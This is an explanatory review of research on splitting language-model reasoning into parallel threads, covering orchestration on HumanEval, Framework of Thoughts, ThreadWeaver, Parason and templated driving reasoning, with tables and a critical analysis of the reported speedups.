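In one programming problem, the task is to find the shortest palindrome that begins with a given string. The policy model chose to split the problem, so the reasoning model wrote a main function that called several smaller functions, then wrote those functions. One of them failed its tests, and the policy model chose to have it corrected using the test results.

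Gimenes and colleagues compared this with fixed plans whose settings they had tuned by automatic search. They used Llama 3.1 405B in both roles and took the tasks from HumanEval.

| Method | Problems solved | Calls for tuning | Calls per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 77.4% | 0 | 1 |
| Fixed plan, most accurate | 67.5% | 2,368 | 24.3 |
| Fixed plan, fewest calls | 60.1% | 4,742 | 8.2 |
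| Policy model | 89.0% | 0 | 5.3 |

The reported 29-point gain is over a fixed plan that did worse than direct prompting. The gain over direct prompting is about 12 points, and the policy model also had test results. A program that simply retried after each failed test would be a stronger baseline. The reported 5.3 calls probably leave out the policy model's votes, since each decision takes five votes.

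The policy model did badly when a task needed many merges. When sorting lists of 32 numbers, it left an average of 0.22 errors, slightly fewer than the best fixed plan. On lists of 64, it left 9.15, compared with 2.22 for the best fixed plan and 5.07 for direct prompting. Merging two sorted lists succeeded only about 60% of the time, and most of the policy model's mistakes on longer lists involved merging. With the smaller Llama 3.1 70B in both roles, the fixed plans did better even on lists of 32.

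Framework of Thoughts, the software by Fricke and colleagues, is a general way to run such changing graphs. Any operation can add or remove later operations while the program runs. Each parallel operation can alter only later operations that are reachable through it alone, so no two can change the same part of the graph.

The program starts every operation as soon as its inputs are ready and stores results in case the same prompt comes up again. The table shows average times and costs per problem. ProbTree breaks a question into a tree of subquestions.

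| Method and task | One call at a time | Parallel | Parallel, stored results | Cost | Cost, stored results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree of Thoughts, Game of 24 | 782 s | 31 s | 22 s | 29.6¢ | 16.1¢ |
| Tree of Thoughts, sorting | 452 s | 39 s | 39 s | 15.9¢ | 15.9¢ |
| Graph of Thoughts, sorting | 259 s | 30 s | 30 s | 5.0¢ | 5.0¢ |
| Graph of Thoughts, merging documents | 145 s | 32 s | 31 s | 6.9¢ | 5.9¢ |
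| ProbTree, MuSiQue | 21.6 s | 10.4 s | 8.9 s | 0.8¢ | 0.7¢ |

Storing results helps in the Game of 24 because different equations often leave the same numbers. Most of the saving comes from reusing results from other puzzles, though. Reuse within a single puzzle cut the cost by only 15%.

The parallel times are sums of call durations along the longest path, so they assume that enough calls can run at once. They show that the original programs wasted much of their time waiting for one call to finish before starting the next. They don't show that a changing graph gives better answers, because none of the three methods builds its structure fully automatically.

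### Training a model to split its own reasoning

Most of these systems prompt a model without training it further. Other researchers have trained models to mark which parts of their own output do not depend on each other. *Self-Orchestrating Language Models* (2026) describes one such system, PASTA, in which a program then has the model write those parts at the same time.

Lian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ThreadWeaver*, applied this idea to the long chains of thought that reasoning models produce. They trained Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model with 8 billion parameters, as follows:

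1. Qwen3-8B solved about 53,000 math problems in the usual way, and the researchers took 1,000 of its correct solutions.
2. GPT-5 looked for stretches of each solution that could run side by side. It marked where each of these threads began and ended, rewrote passages that referred to another thread, and added a short outline of each thread's task. After automatic checks, 959 solutions remained.
3. Qwen3-8B trained on these and then solved all the problems again in the new format. The researchers kept 17,491 correct, well-formed solutions for a second round of training.
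4. In a final stage of reinforcement learning, the model earned a reward for correct answers and a small bonus for shortening the longest path.

A wrong answer earns nothing in the last stage. For a correct one, the reward is

r = 1 + min(0.5 × η, 0.2), where η = 1 − L_longest / L_total

L_total is the number of tokens in the whole solution, and L_longest is the number on its longest path. If a correct solution has 20,000 tokens and a longest path of 16,000, η is 0.2 and the reward is 1.1. The bonus cannot exceed 0.2, so the reward does little to favor speed at the expense of accuracy.

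To solve a new problem, the trained model writes normally until it has finished a list of outlines. A program then calls the model once for each outline, starting a separate thread each time. Each call includes everything written so far, but not what the other threads are writing. When all the threads are done, the program joins their full text and the model continues from there. This splitting and joining can happen several times in one solution.

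The table compares the result with a copy of Qwen3-8B that received the same reinforcement learning but reasons in a single sequence. Token counts are in thousands.

| Benchmark | Accuracy, sequential | Accuracy, threads | Tokens, sequential | Longest path, threads | All tokens, threads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 78.3% | 79.9% | 19.4 | 16.9 | 21.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 61.6% | 60.5% | 24.6 | 24.0 | 27.3 |
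| AMC 2023 | 92.6% | 92.3% | 13.8 | 12.0 | 15.0 |
| MATH500 | 91.8% | 91.4% | 7.2 | 6.4 | 7.7 |
| Minerva Math | 43.9% | 43.7% | 10.6 | 7.3 | 8.4 |
| OlympiadBench | 65.0% | 63.5% | 15.2 | 12.8 | 15.5 |

The threaded model averaged 71.9% accuracy, about the same as the sequential model's 72.2%. Its longest path averaged 13,200 tokens, about 13% less than the sequential model's 15,100. The largest speedup, 1.53 times on Minerva Math, came mostly from shorter solutions, as the threaded model wrote a total of 8,400 tokens per problem compared with the sequential model's 10,600.

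Lian and colleagues also measured actual waiting time on 50 problems from MATH500. The average fell by 12%, from 162 seconds on one GPU to 142 seconds on four. That helps a user with idle GPUs, but it is a poor return for anyone who has to pay for the extra three.

### Are the threads parts or alternatives?

In one printed example, the model evaluates an expression with sines and arcsines. It uses a trigonometric identity in one thread to find the exact answer, 0.09, and calculates the same value numerically in another as a check. Either thread could have produced the answer alone, so the two are alternative solutions rather than subtasks.

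*Parason* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) centers on this distinction, using "subtask parallelism" for parts and "trial parallelism" for alternatives. To measure how common each is, the researchers had a model divide the reasoning of nine models into steps and label each step as a subtask or a trial. On 100 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test across many subjects, trials made up between 51% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) and 76% (GPT-5.5) of the steps. On 100 problems from a math collection, the range was 37% to 69%. Every model had a higher share of trials on Humanity's Last Exam, the harder of the two tests.

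These figures don't measure how much of the reasoning could run in parallel, because every step had to receive one of the two labels. A failed attempt often suggests the next one, which then can't start until the first has finished. The researchers also had only summaries of the commercial models' reasoning.

Parason's training starts from the annotated solutions that Lian and colleagues released. Gemini 3 Flash labeled each parallel block in them as subtasks or trials. For the trials, Qwen3-8B generated additional attempts, and Gemini wrote a goal for each. Qwen3-8B was then trained on the expanded solutions, followed by reinforcement learning. The reward favored correctness and a shorter path, and it could also favor solutions with a larger share of tokens in subtasks or in trials.

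When the trained model opens a parallel block, the program reads the list of branches and sends each to a separate worker. It then returns the text of every branch to the main chain, including failed trials, so the model can use the information in them.

The labels can be hard to apply. In a Game of 24 example with the numbers 6, 9, 9 and 10, the model lists three subtasks: use 6 as a multiplier, try dividing 9 × 10, and look for something simpler. It runs several trials within the first and third, but the only trial within the second produces 9 × 10 ÷ 6 + 9 = 24. Since the answer needed just one of the three subtasks, they were also trials by the paper's own definition.

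Parason's most accurate setting averaged 84.7% on AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC and MATH500, with a longest path of 14,500 tokens. ThreadWeaver averaged 81.0% on the same tests, with a longest path of 14,800 tokens. A Parason setting that penalized long paths reached 83.8% with 12,100 tokens. Rewarding trials and rewarding subtasks gave similar best averages, 84.7% and 84.2%.

The paper also reports a speedup of about 1.7 times. This is the total number of tokens divided by the number on the longest path, so a model can raise it just by writing more in its branches. A breakdown of one run on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 shows how much that matters:

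| Difficulty | Problems | All tokens | Longest path | Parallel | Sequential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 13 | 21,300 | 12,500 | 188 s | 304 s |
| Medium | 11 | 36,800 | 21,200 | 336 s | 465 s |
| Hard | 6 | 50,300 | 29,000 | 487 s | 716 s |

The sequential times correspond to 70 to 80 tokens per second if the model wrote all the same tokens one after another. They therefore probably show how long Parason's own output would take without parallel calls. A model trained to reason in sequence would write fewer tokens.

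Averaged over all 30 problems, Parason's longest path is about 19,000 tokens and its total is about 33,000. Lian and colleagues' sequential model used 19,400 tokens on the same problems, with nearly the same accuracy. The comparison is rough because the two had different training, but it suggests that Parason generated about 70% more text in this run and saved almost no waiting time.

### What limits the speedup?

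Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating Structured Chain-of-Thought in Autonomous Vehicles*, object that general reasoning tasks offer few branches that can run in parallel, and that finding them takes work of its own. Amdahl's law, a standard formula in computing, shows how the first problem limits the gain. If a share f of the work divides evenly among s threads and the rest must run in sequence, the speedup is

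1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

In the solutions that GPT-5 rewrote for ThreadWeaver, about 77% of the tokens were in parallel blocks, with an average of 2.6 threads per block. The formula gives a speedup of about 1.9. Even with unlimited threads, the speedup could not exceed 1 / 0.23, or about 4.3.

The actual ratio of total tokens to the longest path was only 1.35, because the model has to wait for the longest thread and writes the outlines in sequence. When Qwen3-8B produced its own solutions for the second round of training, the ratio fell to 1.22. GPT-5 could look for independent parts in a finished solution, whereas Qwen3-8B had to decide where to split before it knew how the solution would continue.

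The extra text that splitting produces can cancel out much of the remaining gain. On AIME 2025, ThreadWeaver's ratio was 1.18, but its longest path was only 3% shorter than the sequential model's solution because it wrote 11% more in total. Some of the extra text is duplicated work. In one example, two threads both calculated how many times 5 divides 42! and then tested the method on the same smaller numbers.

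Lian and colleagues accept this limit and present ThreadWeaver as a way to speed up problems that have parallel structure. Speedups on individual problems reached 3.56 times, but other problems ran no faster or slightly slower. The same model can also run sequentially, which suits a busy server better.

Gu and colleagues avoid the work of finding branches by returning to a structure that people design. A self-driving car has to account for the same things every time, such as the weather, lanes, traffic signs and nearby objects, so the researchers wrote a template with a field for each and a graph showing which fields depend on others. The model can describe the weather and the lanes at the same time, but it can summarize the traffic rules only after it has described the signs and lights.

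Because the template specifies the branches in advance, the model doesn't have to identify them. Reasoning was 3.1 to 4.1 times as fast as sequential reasoning, and driving decisions were about as accurate. For the smallest model, the time for a complete decision fell from 11.3 to 4.7 seconds. Even without reasoning, a decision took 1.7 seconds, while cars often need ten or more decisions per second.
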